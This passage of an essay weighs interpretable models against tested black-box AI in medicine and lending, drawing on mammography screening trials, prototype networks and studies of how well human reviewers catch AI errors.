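Black-box models can help build interpretable replacements. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses foundation models to choose which combinations of inputs an additive model should include. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) instead tries to make the foundation model itself interpretable. Kernel regression predicts a weighted average of past outcomes, so a user can see which past cases counted most.

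*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) leans towards using a black box with post hoc explanations rather than an interpretable model. Its black box had an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model, and predictors built from the black box's explanations lost little accuracy. This shows that the explanations captured most of the model's predictive patterns, but a patient challenging a decision would need a faithful explanation of that decision, and the result doesn't show that any particular explanation is faithful.

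Rudin has proposed two rules for governments to consider. The first would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. On the 2026 leaderboard, this would seldom rule out foundation models, because they are nearly always at least slightly more accurate. Regulators would have to decide how small a difference to ignore. The second would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This seems more workable, because a hospital could then decide whether an extra 0.017 of AUROC justifies using a model its doctors can't check.

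### Images and free text

An additive model with one curve per pixel would be useless, because a pixel means nothing without its neighbours. Rudin accepts that neural networks perform much better on images, but argues that their designers can make them partly interpretable. Her group's prototype networks work like this:

1. During training, the network picks out parts of training images that are typical of each category, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow.
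2. It compares parts of a new image with these prototypes and scores how similar they are.
3. It adds up the weighted similarities and chooses the category with the highest total.

These networks use the prototypes and similarity scores to calculate their predictions, so the explanation is not constructed afterward. Rudin reports that the networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on.

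A prototype network might have revealed one of the shortcuts in the chest X-ray studies. If it had matched X-rays by the metal left/right markers, a radiologist would have seen a marker among the prototypes. Other shortcuts would be harder to spot. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital, so a network could match two patches of lung because the same machine had taken both X-rays. The radiologist would see two similar patches of lung but not why the network had matched them.

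Concept-based networks explain their answers with named concepts, such as "fluid around the lung", instead of example images. The network first estimates which concepts are present, then calculates its answer from those estimates alone. A doctor who sees that a concept is wrong can correct it and get a new answer. But the step from pixels to concepts is still a black box, and someone usually has to label the concepts in thousands of training images. *XNNTab* (2025) applies a related idea to tabular data. It uses a sparse autoencoder to separate a network's internal features into ones that people can interpret. It beat other interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested, but was slightly less accurate than boosted trees on some of them.

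Someone has to turn free text into columns before a readable model can use it, as the New York team did with its trouble tickets. A language model can now do much of this work. For example, it could extract "severe reaction to penicillin" from a doctor's note and pass it to an additive model. A nurse could check the extracted fact against the note, which is easier than checking a prognosis. But the additive model would miss anything nobody thought to make a column for. There is also no readable equivalent of a system such as MAI-DxO, which selects the next question.

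### The case for testing

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and London argues that they should be willing to use a black box in the same way. On this view, if a carefully designed trial shows that patients do better when doctors use the model, refusing to use it because nobody can explain it would harm patients for the sake of a principle.

Understanding a model can also give people false confidence in it. Anyone could read the hypothetical radiotherapy model, yet using it led to deaths. A trial would have shown the harm.

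The best example of such a trial is a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. The software, Transpara, is a convolutional neural network, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

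| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

(Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the figures in the first row.)

The AI group had 12% fewer cancers between screenings, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse by this measure, and it narrowly did so. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do.

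The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret because sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so finding cancers that would never have caused harm also raises it. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 turned up between screenings. Most of the extra cancers therefore would not have appeared before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or some may have been harmless. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis, which is the detection of harmless cancers.

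Results elsewhere are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. In Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, while false positives fell. Neither was a randomised trial. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines three prospective studies and finds 13% more cancers detected, but the interval ranges from 17% fewer to 55% more. The reviewers advise against using the combined figure because the studies addressed different questions.

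The Swedish trial is still better evidence than exists for most interpretable models. It measured what happened to women in a real screening programme, and people could learn from it without understanding the network's weights.

### What testing can miss

A trial measures average results, which can hide rare failures. The AI group in the Swedish trial included about 53,000 women, so only about five would have had a condition that affects one in 10,000, and probably none of those five would have had breast cancer. If the software always missed cancer in women with that condition, the trial would almost certainly not have revealed it. Someone who knew what to look for might spot such a problem in a readable model, as doctors spotted the rule about asthma and pneumonia.

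Conditions also change after a trial ends. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals and vendors never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI tools in use. It also cites an analysis of AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that most had been tested only on past data from a single site. The comparison with medicines supports black boxes that have passed a good trial, but few have. Epic's sepsis model was in use at hundreds of hospitals before any independent researchers evaluated it.

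Developers keep updating their software after a trial, whereas a drug stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a mammography model. The older version gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both gave it to about 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, and only mammograms with the highest score went to two radiologists. A newer version could therefore change which women get a second reader, and the trial can't show how that would affect them. The full results appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last women joined the trial.

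Testing also does little to help someone challenge a single decision. If a lender's model is right about 95% of applicants, a refused applicant still doesn't know whether she is among the other 5%. With the three-rule list, a defendant can check his age and number of prior offences and show the judge any mistake. With a black box, he would need access to the model to correct the inputs and run it again.

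Interpretable models need testing too, as the first version of Epic's sepsis model showed. The choice is therefore between two tested models, one interpretable and the other a black box that may have been tested more thoroughly.

### Outputs that someone can check

A black box needs less testing if someone can check each output before relying on it. A program can check a proof this way, but nobody can tell whether a prognosis was right until it is too late to change the decision based on it.

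| Output | Who can check it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A proof-checking program | Before anyone relies on it |
| Generator settings | A power-flow program with correct grid data | Before the operator uses them |
| Suspicious spot on a mammogram | A radiologist, then a biopsy | Before treatment |
| Mammogram with nothing marked | A radiologist who reads the whole image again | Before the woman is sent home, but at full cost |
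| Prognosis | Nobody directly | After the outcome, which treatment may have changed |
| Loan refusal | Nobody directly | Usually never, because the applicant doesn't get the loan |

A lender could estimate how often its model wrongly refuses people by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally turn down. The lender would lose money on those who defaulted, and the estimate would not show whether the model was wrong about a particular person it had refused.

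AI helps doctors more with some tasks than with others, perhaps because some of its outputs are easier to check. Sánchez reviewed trials of AI-assisted diagnosis and found clear improvements in limited detection tasks. In one colonoscopy trial, AI assistance raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. The software points to a spot that the doctor can then look at. In a trial of 50 physicians working through complicated written cases, those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so the doctors couldn't easily tell when to accept the model's advice. The trial didn't test this explanation, and GPT-4 is far weaker than current models.

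### Does human review close the gap?

Hospitals and lenders often answer worries about black boxes by having a person make the final decision. This works only if the person can tell when the model is wrong, and several experiments suggest that people often can't.

In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real software would be, and no patient's care depended on the answers, so the effect in practice may be smaller.

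People can also miss things because the software has not marked them. Ten British screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The sample was small and contained an unusual number of AI errors, but the size of the drop is worrying because human readers are most needed in these cases.

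Training may not be enough to prevent this. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. Physicians also defer to people, and wrong advice harmed their accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert.

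Relying on AI could also weaken the skills that reviewers need. At four Polish endoscopy centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so something else may have caused the drop.

Reviewers can make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. If a model is more accurate than the doctor, as GPT-4 was on the written cases, overruling it may be more likely to introduce an error than to remove one. A doctor is most useful as a reviewer when they have information the model wasn't given, such as a fact missing from the record. A readable model makes it easier to use that information because the doctor can see what the model has left out.

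Review is also more useful if the reviewer makes a judgement before seeing the model's. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read mammograms without knowing the AI's result. One radiologist and the AI, working separately, found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists did. This arrangement keeps the radiologist from deferring to the AI in the first reading and still saves a radiologist's time. But it requires a person who can do the task alone, and no doctor can separately estimate every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes.
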